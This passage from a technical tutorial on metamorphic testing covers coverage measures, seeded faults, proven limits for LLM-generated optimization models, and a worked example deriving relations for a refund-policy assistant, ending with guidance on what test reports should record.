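The last is the standard formula for the sine of a tripled angle. Four wrong functions also satisfy all three relations: 0, −sin *x*, sin 3*x* and sin 5*x*. For sin 5*x*, the first relation holds because

$$\sin(5(\pi - x)) = \sin(5\pi - 5x) = \sin 5x.$$

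The second holds because sin(−5*x*) = −sin 5*x*, and the third because the tripling formula works for every angle, including 5*x*. The same argument applies to sin *kx* for any odd *k*, so *C* contains infinitely many wrong functions.

The tester can add a known value, f(π/2) = 1, which is an ordinary test with an oracle. This rules out 0, −sin *x* and sin 3*x*, whose values at π/2 are 0, −1 and −1, but not sin 5*x*, whose value there is 1. Adding more known values helps less than one might expect, since sin 25*x* satisfies all three relations and also gives the right answer at 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2, the five angles whose sines people know by heart. It matches sin *x* at these angles because 24*x* is a whole number of full turns at each of them.

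Another fact removes all the wrong functions at once. For small angles the sine of *x* is almost equal to *x*, so f(*x*)/*x* must approach 1 as *x* approaches 0. To see why this is enough, divide any angle *x* by 3 repeatedly until it is tiny, then apply the tripling relation *n* times to get back:

$$f(x) = \sin\big(3^n \arcsin f(x/3^n)\big).$$

As *n* grows, f(*x*/3ⁿ) gets close enough to *x*/3ⁿ that the expression in brackets approaches *x*, so f(*x*) = sin *x*. In practice, a tester could check that the program returns about 0.001 for an angle of 0.001, since sin 5*x* would give about 0.005 and sin 25*x* about 0.025. This one check is more useful here than checking the five familiar angles.

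### Language models that satisfy the relations

Like the function 0, a model that always answers "I don't know" satisfies every invariance relation. So does a refund assistant that rejects every request. Testers often exempt "I don't know" from negation tests, in which case the model doesn't fail those either.

Whether this model is faulty depends on the specification. If the specification is "Give the correct answer or say that you don't know", the model satisfies it and so belongs to *S*, and the specification needs changing. If it is "Answer whenever the document contains the answer", the model violates it, and the tester can expose the fault with one question that the document clearly answers. That question serves the same purpose as the known value f(π/2) = 1.

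The counterpart of −sin *x* is a fact-checking system that reverses every correct answer. It satisfies invariance relations, and it passes the negation test because its answers to a statement and its negation still differ. Joining two statements with "and" exposes the error. Given one true and one false statement, the system labels the true one "false" and the false one "true". Their conjunction is false, so the system labels it "true", although it has labelled one of the parts "false".

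Many wrong systems can satisfy even a full set of logical relations. Suppose a tester builds every statement in a test from *n* independent facts, using only "not" and "and". A system that satisfies all the relations must answer as if some combination of the facts were true and the rest false, and there are 2ⁿ such combinations. With 20 facts, there are 1,048,576 consistent patterns of answers, and only one is correct. Each time the tester labels one of the basic facts as true or false, the number of possible patterns halves, so the tester needs 20 labels to identify the correct one.

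### What one label adds

A single correct label fixes the answer for every input that the tester can reach from it by valid changes. If *x* ~ *x′* means that a series of such changes leads from *x* to *x′*, and each change preserves the correct answer, then for every system in *C*

$$f(x) = y \text{ and } x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = y.$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 reviews and 20 paraphrases of each, or 21,000 texts in total, and every text is labelled "positive" or "negative". Without relations, a system could label the texts in 2²¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The invariance relations reduce this to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, because all versions of a review must get the same label. Labelling one version of each review then leaves only one possible labelling of all the texts, so the tester needs 1,000 labels instead of 21,000. A tester who can label only 50 texts should therefore take them from 50 different reviews.

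Some relations pass on less information than others. A valid negation relation reverses a known answer to a yes-or-no question, which gives the tester a new label. An ordering relation gives only a limit. If "good" should score 7, "excellent" should score at least 7. In the tripling relation, the value at *x* fixes the value at 3*x*, but working back from 3*x* means solving a cubic equation, which leaves up to three possible values at *x*.

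Long chains of changes are risky because label errors and tolerances add up. In the human check by Chen and Besenk, 94.7% of the follow-up inputs that passed the entailment filter kept their label. At that rate, if errors were independent and never cancelled out, only about 58% of texts paraphrased ten times in a row would still have the original label. Similarly, if a test allows each score to differ by 0.1 from the previous one, ten steps can move the score by 1.0 without a violation. Making every follow-up input directly from the labelled text avoids both problems.

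### Counting relations for each input

Ideally, a tester would list every property that the specification implies and report the share that the tests cover. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, argue that nobody can produce such a list, so they count relations instead. Their measure, *k*-relation coverage, starts from an ordinary set of test requirements *E*, for example that every statement of a program must run at least once. A requirement is fully covered if some source input meets it and the tester uses that input with at least *k* relations. With *m*(*t*) for the number of relations used with source input *t*, the measure is

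$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E} \min\left(1,\; \max_{t \text{ meets } r} \frac{m(t)}{k}\right),$$

where a requirement that no input meets contributes 0.

Their example is a program with eight statements that computes sines and cosines, tested with four source inputs and *k* = 3. For two of the statements, the best input has one relation, which contributes 1/3 each. For five, the best input has two relations, which contributes 2/3 each. No input runs the last statement. The coverage is (2/3 + 10/3) ÷ 8 = 1/2. (The paper gives 11/24 because it enters 1/3 for one statement where its own formula gives 2/3.)

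Fu and colleagues tried the measure on seven programs, from a 101-line baggage-fee calculator to grep, a widely used text-search tool, with 3,229 seeded faults in total. Tests with a higher *k* detected more faults on average, but once *k* reached 2 or 3, depending on how they chose the source inputs, further relations from the same collection added little. Many faults could still have gone undetected, because the upper limit in the comparison was what all the collected relations could detect together.

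The study also found a real fault in one of the seven programs, which splits text into units such as words and numbers. Researchers had used this program in experiments for over a decade without noticing that it mishandled text with an opening quotation mark but no closing one. The relation that exposed the fault requires that, when the closing mark and everything after it are removed, the new output is part of the old one.

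Part of this measure works for language models, because the requirements don't have to be program statements. Fu and colleagues also used types of input taken from the specification. For a customer-service model, these could be questions in each supported language, with a negation, or about each product. Reporting whether at least three relations tested each type of question would reveal obvious gaps.

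The number of relations is a weak measure of how much of a specification they test. Paraphrase, typing-error and reordering tests on every type of input give full coverage for *k* = 3, but a classifier that always answers "neutral" passes them all. Fu and colleagues intend the *k* relations to have different forms of output relation. That condition matters more than the number, although a model with a consistent false belief could pass even when it is met.

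### Why code coverage means little for model weights

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that a test runs. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) adapts it to pairs of inputs. Its example is a function that should return the difference between two numbers. If the first number is larger, the function correctly subtracts the second from it. Otherwise, it subtracts the first from the second but wrongly adds 1.

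One valid relation swaps the two numbers, and another adds the same amount to both. For 2 and 3 the function returns 2, and for 3 and 2 it returns 1, so swapping exposes the fault. Adding 3 to both numbers gives 5 and 6, for which the function again returns 2, so that relation holds. With enough inputs, both relations run every line of the function, and ordinary code coverage rates them equally. They differ in that swapping makes one input run the faulty line and the other avoid it. The new measure therefore counts the code that exactly one of the two inputs runs:

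$$MC(t_a, t_b) = \mathrm{Cov}(t_a) \,\triangle\, \mathrm{Cov}(t_b).$$

Ba and colleagues examined 64 bugs in databases, a compiler and programs that solve logical formulas. For 50 of them, the measure counted at least one line that developers changed to fix the bug. But metamorphic testing had found all 64 bugs, so the result can't show where the bugs that metamorphic testing missed were. A second experiment better shows the measure's practical value. Testing two databases for 24 hours found an average of 6.2 bugs when the measure guided the choice of new test inputs, compared with 4.4 when ordinary code coverage guided it and 6.5 when a measure designed specifically for databases did.

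Neither form of code coverage is much use for a language model. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and it performs nearly the same operations on every text, multiplying numbers that represent the text by billions of stored weights. A single prompt can therefore bring ordinary coverage close to 100%. The source input and the follow-up input run almost the same lines, so the difference in coverage is close to zero for every relation, good or bad. The weights hold what the model has learned, but they are data, and running the code that reads them does not test what they contain.

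Ba and colleagues describe a similar case as a limitation. A one-line program adds 1,000 to its input, and for very large inputs the result exceeds the largest number the computer can store. The relation that a larger input must give a larger output can expose this fault, even though both inputs run the same line and the measure is therefore zero. They found no such case among the bugs they studied and consider it rare, but it is normal with a language model.

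A tester could record which of the model's internal units respond to each input, rather than which lines of code run. But the specification does not define which units should respond, and a false belief may involve the same units as true ones. Code coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that extracts text from files, though *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing* (2024) reports that ranking relations by code coverage can put them in an inaccurate order.

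Random sampling gives a measure that does apply to language models. If a model violates a relation with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent test groups all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 randomly chosen test groups produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the model violates the relation less than about 0.3% of the time for inputs of that kind. This doesn't measure how often the model's answers are correct.

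### Seeded faults and "complete" sets

A tester can measure which faults a set of relations detects by introducing faults deliberately. In an ordinary program, this usually means changing one operation, such as a plus to a minus. In a language system, the tester can add code around the model, such as code that deletes "not" from every input before it reaches the model. The table shows which of four relations would detect five seeded faults in an otherwise correct fact-checking system, given suitable inputs.

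| Seeded fault | Add or remove "not" | Paraphrase | Double negation | Join with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always answers "true" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Answers "false" if the statement contains "not", otherwise "true" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverses every correct answer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Believes one myth in every wording | No | No | No | No |

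*Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) studies how to find the smallest complete set of relations from such a table. A set is complete if it detects every fault that at least one candidate relation detects. In this example, three relations are enough: the "not" test, the "and" test, and either paraphrase or double negation. The myth doesn't count against completeness because no candidate detects it.

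Finding the smallest complete set is equivalent to the Set Cover problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. The tester can instead repeatedly pick the relation that detects the most remaining faults. For *q* faults, the resulting set is at most 1 + ln *q* times as large as the smallest one. For 100 faults, this limit is about 5.6 times.

Testers can simplify the table by keeping one fault from each class, such as one fault in handling negation. Li and colleagues prove when this is safe. For each fault left out, the tester must have kept some fault such that every relation that detects the kept fault also detects the omitted one. In the table, a tester who keeps only "ignores 'not'" from the negation faults might choose only the "not" test, which misses the system that answers "false" whenever it finds "not". Keeping that second fault instead is safe, because both relations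 that detect it also detect the system that ignores "not".

The number of fault classes is therefore a poor guide to the number of relations needed. In one of the study's cases, a smallest complete set for nine classes of faults contained 19 relations. All the experiments tested scientific software with one fault at a time, so they don't show how many relations are needed to test a language model.

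Under this definition, adding a candidate relation can make a complete set incomplete. Suppose none of the source inputs is in capital letters, and the tester adds a sixth fault, a system that answers "false" to any statement in capitals but is otherwise correct. None of the four relations detects this fault with these inputs, so the three chosen relations remain "complete". If the tester then adds a relation that puts the whole statement in capitals, the new relation detects the fault and the same three relations become incomplete. A claim of completeness therefore means little without the source inputs, the list of faults, the list of candidate relations and the number of faults that no candidate detected. Li and colleagues report that, in a sample of routines from OpenBLAS, a numerical library, five relations formed a complete set for seven faults, and one further fault remained undetected.

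The list can contain only faults that somebody has thought of and knows how to seed. Faults that affect a whole system, like those in the table, are also easier to detect than most real ones. For example, a model that mishandles "not" only in long questions about tax may pass thousands of tests on other subjects.

### How close relations come to an oracle

Metamorphic testing can work much better on ordinary programs than the example of the infinitely many wrong sine functions suggests. In *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) found that a small number of diverse relations detected faults about as well as an oracle, even when testers chose them without a systematic method. Inexperienced testers could identify enough suitable relations after very little training.

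This is possible because a detection rate depends on which faults occur, not on how many are conceivable. A programmer is unlikely to write sin 25*x* by accident, and more likely to treat an angle in radians as degrees, which produces sin(π*x*/180). That function violates f(π − *x*) = f(*x*), since it gives 0 at 0 and about 0.055 at π. Most mistakes in a formula probably break its symmetries in a similar way, so a few different relations are enough to expose them.

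Language models learn many of their faults from text. They can learn a popular myth along with the conclusions people have drawn from it, and such an error satisfies many relations at once. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, single relations missed most wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' finding is a good reason to choose different kinds of relations, but testers shouldn't assume that a few relations will come as close to an oracle for a language model.

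### Proven limits for optimization models

Researchers have proved what relations can detect in one kind of language-model output, the optimization model. A user describes a planning problem in words, and a language model turns the description into a set of equations and limits from which standard software calculates the best plan. The software may return a plausible plan even if the equations describe a different problem from the user's.

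Suppose a courier must deliver 100 parcels as cheaply as possible. Each trip carries 5 parcels and costs $10, and the courier can make at most 30 trips. The cheapest plan is 20 trips for $200. If the language model leaves the 30-trip limit out of its equations, the answer is still $200, so checking the total cost against a correct label doesn't reveal the mistake. Raising the limit to 40 doesn't reveal it either, because the relation requires only that the cost not rise. Lowering the limit to 0 does reveal it, because the correct equations then have no solution, while the faulty ones still give $200.

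Li and Hai (July 2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, derived a set of such tests from optimization theory. Each test depends on the role the description gives a number, such as a limit, a requirement or a price. They prove that equations that respect these roles pass every test, so *S* is a subset of *C*. All 326 correct optimization models they checked passed every test.

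An earlier method lowers a limit to almost nothing and reports a fault if the result changes by less than 5%. In the same experiment, it flagged 54.9% of the correct models, because a correct result does not always change when a limit falls. For example, if a second courier can make the same trips at the same price, lowering the first courier's limit should not change the total cost. Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this problem, because any threshold above zero flags some correct models and a threshold of zero never flags anything.

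They also prove that their tests cannot detect certain errors:

- **All prices multiplied by the same amount.** If the equations double every price, every comparison between plans stays the same. Li and Hai consider this harmless because the best plan doesn't change, although a user who relies on the total cost would see twice the real figure. A sentiment system that scores every review one point too high is similar, since it satisfies every ordering relation as long as no score reaches the end of the scale.
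- **An extra limit that never matters in the tests.** An invented limit of 10,000 trips has no effect until a test requires more trips than that.
- **One number multiplied by a constant.** If the equations treat 5 parcels per trip as 50, raising the number still lowers the cost or leaves it the same, as it should. No test that changes only one number can reveal the error.

Swapping two interchangeable parts of a problem can expose the last kind of error. Suppose Anna carries 5 parcels per trip and Ben carries 8, each trip costs $10, and there are 200 parcels. The cheapest plan is 25 trips by Ben for $250. If Anna and Ben swap capacities, the cheapest plan is 25 trips by Anna, also for $250. Faulty equations that multiply Anna's capacity by ten give $40 before the swap and $30 after it, which violates the relation that the lowest cost should stay the same.

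To check these predictions, Li and Hai created 6,947 faulty versions covering eleven kinds of error. The tests detected none of the 326 versions with doubled prices and none of the 326 with an unnecessary limit. They detected 38.8% of those with one number multiplied by ten, nearly all of them through swapping. They also detected every version that maximised what it should have minimised, or the reverse.

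Relations can catch errors even when a label is available. Among eight kinds of error that the tests could in principle detect, 23.8% of the faulty versions still gave the correct result for the original numbers. A label for that result would have missed all of these, but the relations exposed 40.4% of them because they check how the equations respond when the numbers change.

A language model that judges the equations can find more errors than the relations do, but it also raises false alarms. On a sample of 132 faulty and 60 correct versions, a majority vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash identified 93.2% of the faulty versions and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. The relations identified 47.7% of the faulty versions and flagged none of the correct ones.

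These results used descriptions in which people had already marked the problem's structure. Without those annotations, the tests detected 29.2% of all faulty versions instead of 44.5%, and the detection rate for missing limits fell from 42.9% to zero. The expectation that a limit of 0 should make the problem unsolvable has to come from a separate statement of the problem, because it can't be derived from equations that lack the limit.

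In real use, a language model also has to identify the role of each number in the description. Li and Hai looked at 562 generated optimization models whose results matched the label, and the tests flagged 155. About 23% of the flagged models had defects that the correct result had hidden. The tests flagged the other 77% because the language model had misread the description, for example by taking the number of parcels per trip for a limit. The proof that correct equations always pass applies only if the tester has read the specification correctly.

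## Deriving relations from a written specification

A shop's refund policy shows well how a tester gets from written requirements to relations, because it is short and most questions about it have clear answers. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions about refunds. With each message, the assistant receives this policy:

1. Customers can return an unused item for a refund up to and including the 30th day after purchase.
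2. Gift cards are not refundable.
3. A refund covers the price of the item but not the delivery charge.
4. The shop pays refunds to the original payment method.

The assistant returns a decision ("yes", "no" or "not covered"), an amount, the clause it relied on and a reply to the customer. The shop has seven requirements:

- Deadline: approve refunds for unused items up to day 30 and refuse them afterwards.
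- Exclusion: refuse refunds for gift cards.
- Amount: refund the price of the item and nothing else.
- Relevance: base the decision only on facts that matter under the policy.
- Gaps: answer "not covered" when no clause settles the question.
- Clause: quote the clause that decides the case.
- Tone: be polite and clear, even when refusing.

Only the deadline, the exclusion and the amount come directly from the policy. The other requirements describe how the assistant should behave, so someone at the shop has to write them down separately.

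### Five relations for the refund assistant

The source input is the message "I bought an unused kettle for $40, plus $5 delivery, 29 days ago. Can I have a refund?" The correct answer is "yes", with a refund of $40.

Shuffling the four clauses should not change the decision or the amount, because no clause uses a word such as "this" to refer to another.

Adding small talk should also leave both unchanged. A remark about the weather is safe to add, but "My sister says it makes great tea" suggests that somebody has used the kettle, which matters under clause 1.

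Moving the purchase from 29 to 31 days ago should change the decision from "yes" to "no". The tester has to restrict this relation to unused items other than gift cards, because the correct decision on a gift card is "no" for both purchase dates.

Doubling the price of the kettle should double the refund and leave the decision the same. The delivery charge stays at $5, so the test can reveal an assistant that refunds it by mistake. The relation would be invalid if the shop kept a fixed $5 fee from every refund, because the correct refund would then rise from $35 to $75, which is more than double.

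Deleting clause 1, which governs the case, should change the decision to "not covered". In other cases, another clause may apply once the governing clause is deleted. If the customer asks about an unused gift card and the tester deletes clause 2, clause 1 applies to the gift card as it does to any other item, and the correct decision changes from "no" to "yes". The tester therefore has to work out what the remaining clauses imply.

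Even for the kettle, some readers would infer from clause 2 that everything except gift cards is refundable. The shop can settle this by specifying that the assistant may approve a refund only if a clause grants one. Working out the relation exposed a gap in the specification, which the shop should fix whether or not it runs the test.

The table shows which requirements the five relations test and what else the tester needs.

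| Requirement | Relations that test part of it | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Move the date | A label for day 30 |
| Exclusion | None | A label for a question about a gift card |
| Amount | Double the price | A label for one refund |
| Relevance | Shuffle, small talk, double the price | Other facts to vary, such as the customer's name |
| Gaps | Delete the clause | Labels for questions that the full policy doesn't cover |
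| Clause | None | A rule that the quoted words must occur in the policy, and a person to judge whether they decide the case |
| Tone | None | Human judgement |

The tester could add a relation for the exclusion by replacing the kettle with a gift card and requiring the decision to change from "yes" to "no". A relation for tone is harder to write. It could require the reply to an angry customer to be as polite as the reply to a calm one, but an assistant that is rude to both would pass.

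### Why the date relation works

Suppose an assistant approves refunds up to *L* days after purchase, where *L* should be 30. The tester asks about a purchase *a* days ago and another *b* days ago, with *a* less than *b*, and requires the decision to change from "yes" to "no". The assistant passes exactly when

$$a \leq L < b.$$

When the inputs are 29 and 31 days, only an assistant that applies a limit of 29 or 30 days passes. The test is this precise because the tester chose the dates to fit the policy's 30-day limit. The relation gives the correct decision for both inputs, so it amounts to two labelled tests.

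A tester who did not know the limit could still require that an older purchase never be easier to return. If the assistant refuses a refund after *a* days, it must also refuse one after *b* days. This relation is valid for any shop with a deadline, but an assistant can satisfy it by applying any value of *L* or by approving every refund. The relation detects only erratic behaviour, such as refusing on day 35 and approving on day 40.

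Requiring only that the two decisions differ would also be weaker, because an assistant that refuses before the deadline and approves after it would pass.

The strictest choice is 30 and 31 days, because only *L* = 30 passes. Clause 1 makes clear whether day 30 counts. If the policy instead said "within 30 days" and left this unclear, a tester might prefer 29 and 31 days, because the correct decisions would be the same under either reading.

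### Which faults survive

The next table lists ten seeded faults in an otherwise correct assistant and shows which of the five relations would detect each one, given suitable inputs.

| Seeded fault | Shuffle | Small talk | 29 to 31 days | Double the price | Delete clause 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ignores the purchase date | No | No | Yes | No | No |
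| Uses a 60-day limit | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Refuses on day 30 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ignores the last clause of the policy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Takes the last number in the message for the days since purchase | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refunds the delivery charge too | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refunds half the price | No | No | No | No | No |
| Guesses when the policy has no rule | No | No | No | No | Yes |
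| Is rude to customers | No | No | No | No | No |

The assistant that always refuses passes the price test because its refund is $0 both times, and twice zero is zero. The assistant that refunds the delivery charge fails it because its refund rises from $45 to $85 instead of $90. An assistant that refunds half the price would also pass, because its refund doubles from $20 to $40, even though both amounts are wrong.

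Some faults show up only if the test is built a certain way. A shuffle exposes the assistant that ignores the last clause only if it puts an important clause last. A random order puts clause 1 there only one time in four, so the tester should put each clause last in turn. The small talk has to contain a number and come at the end of the message, for example "We got our last kettle 12 years ago, and the one before lasted 40."

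The five relations do not detect three faults, which are refusing a refund on day 30, refunding only half the price, and being rude. A single question about a kettle bought 30 days ago, labelled with the correct answer "yes, $40", would catch the first two. Using 30 and 31 days in the date relation would also catch the first. Someone has to read the replies to find the rudeness.

The same labelled question also detects the assistant that always refuses and the one that refunds the delivery charge. A second label, for day 31, detects the assistant that ignores the date and the one with the 60-day limit. The two labels therefore detect six of the ten faults. The five relations detect seven, and the labels and relations together detect nine.

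Labels work well here because the policy is short and clear. The tester can even write a small program that works out the correct decision from the item, its condition and the number of days, and use it to check the model's decisions on thousands of invented messages.

Relations help more with real messages, which may be long, vague or about several purchases at once. The tester can shuffle the clauses or add a remark about the weather for 10,000 such messages without reading any of them. The date relation needs more work, because someone has to find the date in each message and confirm that the item qualifies. In this example, the relations that need the least knowledge of the policy also detect the fewest faults.

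### How well language models propose relations

A shop with a 40-page policy may want a language model to propose the relations. People don't always propose them reliably either. Li and Hai describe the source of relations as metamorphic testing's perennial weakness, because testers guess them, mine them from data or collect them from crowds, and so can't be sure they are valid.

Luu, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, asked GPT-4 for relations for nine systems and examined the first 100 distinct candidates for each. Researchers had previously used metamorphic testing on only five of the nine. Experts classified every candidate as correct, incorrect or "unjustifiable", meaning too vague to judge.

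| System | Tested this way before | Correct candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of a list | Yes | 96 |
| Object detection for self-driving cars | Yes | 48 |
| Shortest path | Yes | 37 |
| Sine | Yes | 15 |
| Frequency analysis of a time series | No | 13 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 8 |
| Traffic light control | No | 3 |
| Home security camera | No | 2 |
| Weather forecasting | No | 0 |

Of the 900 candidates, 222 (about 25%) were correct. The share was 41% for systems that researchers had tested before and 4.5% for the others. GPT-4's training data may have included published relations for the previously tested systems, but those systems also include the simplest programs, so it is hard to tell which explains the higher share. A shop's own policy is more like the systems that hadn't been tested, since nobody has published relations for it.

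Two experts judged the 900 candidates, disagreed on 64, and settled those by discussion. Their agreement was high even after correcting for chance (κ = 0.86), which suggests that people who know a system well can check relations consistently.

Many of the vague candidates could never fail. One, for linear regression (fitting a line to data), was that replacing missing data with a constant "may" affect the coefficients. A program satisfies this whether its coefficients change or not. The equivalent for the refund assistant would be "Adding details about the item may change the decision." Such a relation adds passed tests to a report without testing anything. Luu and colleagues fixed the regression example by requiring the new values to lie on the fitted line, which means the coefficients must stay the same.

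In *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 37 systems from earlier research on metamorphic testing. Of the candidates GPT-3.5 generated, 29.86% were valid, compared with 43.79% for a later version of GPT-4. Most of the valid relations were also new. For GPT-4, 38.63% of all candidates were valid relations that no earlier study had identified.

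Giving the model more guidance seems to help it find relations. Zheng and colleagues' method, SVPrompt-MR, explains metamorphic testing to the model, has it check its candidate relations against knowledge of the field, and uses experts' feedback to revise the prompt. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, the method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

Models can also help check relations. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) examined using GPT models to both generate and evaluate relations. But if a model misreads a clause when it writes a relation, a similar model may misread it the same way when checking that relation.

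A tester can also check candidate relations against a small program that applies the refund policy correctly. If that program violates a relation, the relation is invalid. If the program satisfies the relation and so does every version with a seeded fault, the relation may be too vague to be useful. These checks remove many bad candidates before an expert has to read them, but they don't prove that the remaining relations are valid.

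### From written rules to executable tests

Tax rules resemble a refund policy, with more conditions and exceptions. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, tried to have language models turn 33 properties from American tax documents into logical formulas. According to one property, a married couple filing jointly must get at least as much tax benefit if one spouse is disabled as a similar couple would otherwise get. In simplified form, the formula is

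$$x \equiv_{b} y, \quad b(x), \quad \neg b(y) \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \geq F(y).$$

Here *b* means that the spouse is blind, *F* is the result of the tax return, and the first condition requires *x* and *y* to be the same in every respect except *b*. (The original sentence has "disabled" where the formula has only blindness, so even the reference translation changed the meaning.)

The models' most common mistake was to leave out the condition that everything else is the same. For the refund assistant, "an older purchase is never easier to return" is valid only for otherwise identical purchases. Without that condition, a correct assistant violates the relation by refusing a refund for a used kettle bought 10 days ago and approving one for an unused kettle bought 20 days ago. The models also tended to copy the "≥" sign from the examples in the prompt, even when the property required the opposite.

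Srinivas and Das rated the formulas from 1 to 5, where 3 means one mistake and 2 means two. GPT-3.5's best average was 3.16, with two worked examples and a prompt that split the task into two steps. On properties with six or more conditions, the same method averaged 2.13. People had already picked out the 33 properties, so the models did not have to find them in the tax documents.

In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, Shin, Pastore and colleagues gave GPT-4 a technical document and asked it to find sentences about the system's inputs and outputs, then to rewrite those sentences as relations. Asking for everything in a single query had not produced meaningful relations. They used a further series of prompts to turn the relations into code.

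They tried the first part on four documents (83 pages in total) about engineering software from Siemens. GPT-4 produced 50 relations, which three people at the company rated. Two of them rated the same 14 relations, so there were 64 ratings.

| Statement about the relation | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| It is easy to understand | 49 of 64 (77%) |
| Testing should consider the property it describes | 41 of 64 (64%) |
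| It helps identify the expected outputs | 18 of 64 (28%) |

One rater said that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders of what to test, but too general to derive tests from. For the refund policy, a relation such as "Changing the purchase date should affect eligibility" would probably get similar ratings. It is easy to understand and concerns something important, but it doesn't specify which dates to use or which decisions to expect.

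For the second part, Shin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn ten existing relations for a web application into code. One of the researchers, who knew the programming language well, judged 107 of the 136 statements correct (79%). The other 29 average about three per relation, and one faulty statement may be enough to spoil a test. Ten of the errors were misuses of a single construct and easy to fix. Others changed what the code tested. In three cases, the code left out the comparison between the source output and the follow-up output. In another, it checked that a page was an error page when it should have checked that it was not.

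One of the study's examples shows that code can follow a relation closely and still be wrong. The relation requires that adding a filter to a shop search either reduce the number of results or make them match the filter better. If every result already matches the filter, a correct search returns the same list, with no fewer results and no better match, so the code would raise a false alarm.

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But even with a better model, the tester still has to settle what the policy means, because clause 2 alone doesn't establish whether the shop intends everything except gift cards to be refundable.

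### Choosing relations on a limited budget

Running five relations on 1,000 messages takes 6,000 calls to the assistant, one for each original message and one for each follow-up. With 240 relations it would take 241,000. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) looked for a way to choose a small group of relations automatically.

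They started with 240 relations made from 42 kinds of change, such as deleting characters or replacing words with synonyms, and allowed up to four relations to be combined in one test. Their programs began with random groups of relations, kept the better ones, and mixed and altered them over many rounds. A good group causes many violations at a low cost in tokens. In the version with a single score, the search minimises

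$$0.5\,(1 - r s) + 0.5\,c,$$

where *r* is the failure rate, *s* is the similarity between the original and changed texts, and *c* is the cost on a standard scale. The similarity discourages changes that garble the text. In their example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 gets 0.29 for *rs*. Another with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 gets only 0.07, although it causes twice as many violations.

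Hyun and colleagues tested this on sentiment analysis and summarisation with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All four search methods found better groups than random selection. MOEA/D scored best but took roughly 12 to 18 hours per search on sentiment analysis, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the others. A simpler method that combines both aims in one score scored nearly as well. Three changes kept appearing in the best groups: replacing letters with digits, as in "m33t" for "meet", adding a random word, and substituting synonyms.

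Each search used about 3.5 million tokens, so it saves money only if the tester reuses the chosen relations many times. The score also increases with violations that are not real faults, which can occur when adding a random word changes the meaning of a message.

For the refund assistant, the larger problem is that the search doesn't account for requirements. If the current version handles dates correctly, the date relation causes no violations, so the search can drop it. The shop would then have no test to detect a later version that switched to a 60-day limit. This kind of search can find weaknesses in the current model, but a shop that wants to check every new version should choose its relations by requirement.

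A cheaper way to choose relations is to use the table of seeded faults. Each of the five relations detects a fault that the others miss, so dropping any of them would leave a fault undetected. If the budget allows only two, the date relation and any other together detect four faults, so the shop has to choose the second by deciding which fault would do the most harm. The deletion relation is a good choice because it detects guessing when the policy has no rule, which could commit the shop to refunds it never offered.

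### Metamorphic testing in international standards

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the international standard for test techniques, recognises metamorphic testing as an established technique. It lists metamorphic testing among the techniques for designing tests from a specification, between random testing and requirements-based testing. The current edition is the second, published in October 2021.

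The standard's part on measurement also has an entry for metamorphic testing coverage, but this doesn't give testers an agreed target. Fu and colleagues cite the standard as evidence that metamorphic testing lacks criteria for how much testing is enough, and they propose measuring relations per input to fill this gap. A team that reports using metamorphic testing "in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4" has therefore named a recognised technique, but a reader can't infer how many relations the team used or how many requirements those relations tested.

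Other ISO documents deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 covers testing AI-based systems, but it is a technical report, which provides information and does not set requirements, so it cannot impose a minimum level of coverage. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. These are separate from 29119-4, so a claim to follow one of them needs its own evidence.

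### What a test report should record

Suppose the shop announces that its assistant "passed 5,000 metamorphic tests". Nobody can check or interpret this claim without more information. The test report should record:

- The specification, with the exact policy text, its date and the requirements for the assistant's behaviour. If the policy doesn't make clear whether day 30 counts, the report should state which reading the tester used.
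- The system, including the model's name and version, the instruction, the settings and any software that processes the messages. The date of the test matters too, because a provider may change a model without changing its name.
- Each relation in full, with its exclusions and the required outputs. "Changed the purchase date" could mean the strict test from 30 to 31 days or the weak rule about older purchases.
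- Who checked that the relations are valid, how they did it and how often they disagreed.
- The source of the messages and how the tester selected them, together with the follow-up inputs and the program or prompt that produced them. Customers' messages may have to stay private, but an auditor could still inspect them.
- The rules for comparing outputs, including any similarity threshold and whether "not covered" counts as a pass.
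- The number of test groups run, discarded and violated for each relation. If 4,900 of the 5,000 tests added small talk and 100 changed the date, passing them all puts the failure rate below about 0.06% for small talk but only below about 3% for dates, with 95% confidence in each case and for randomly chosen messages.
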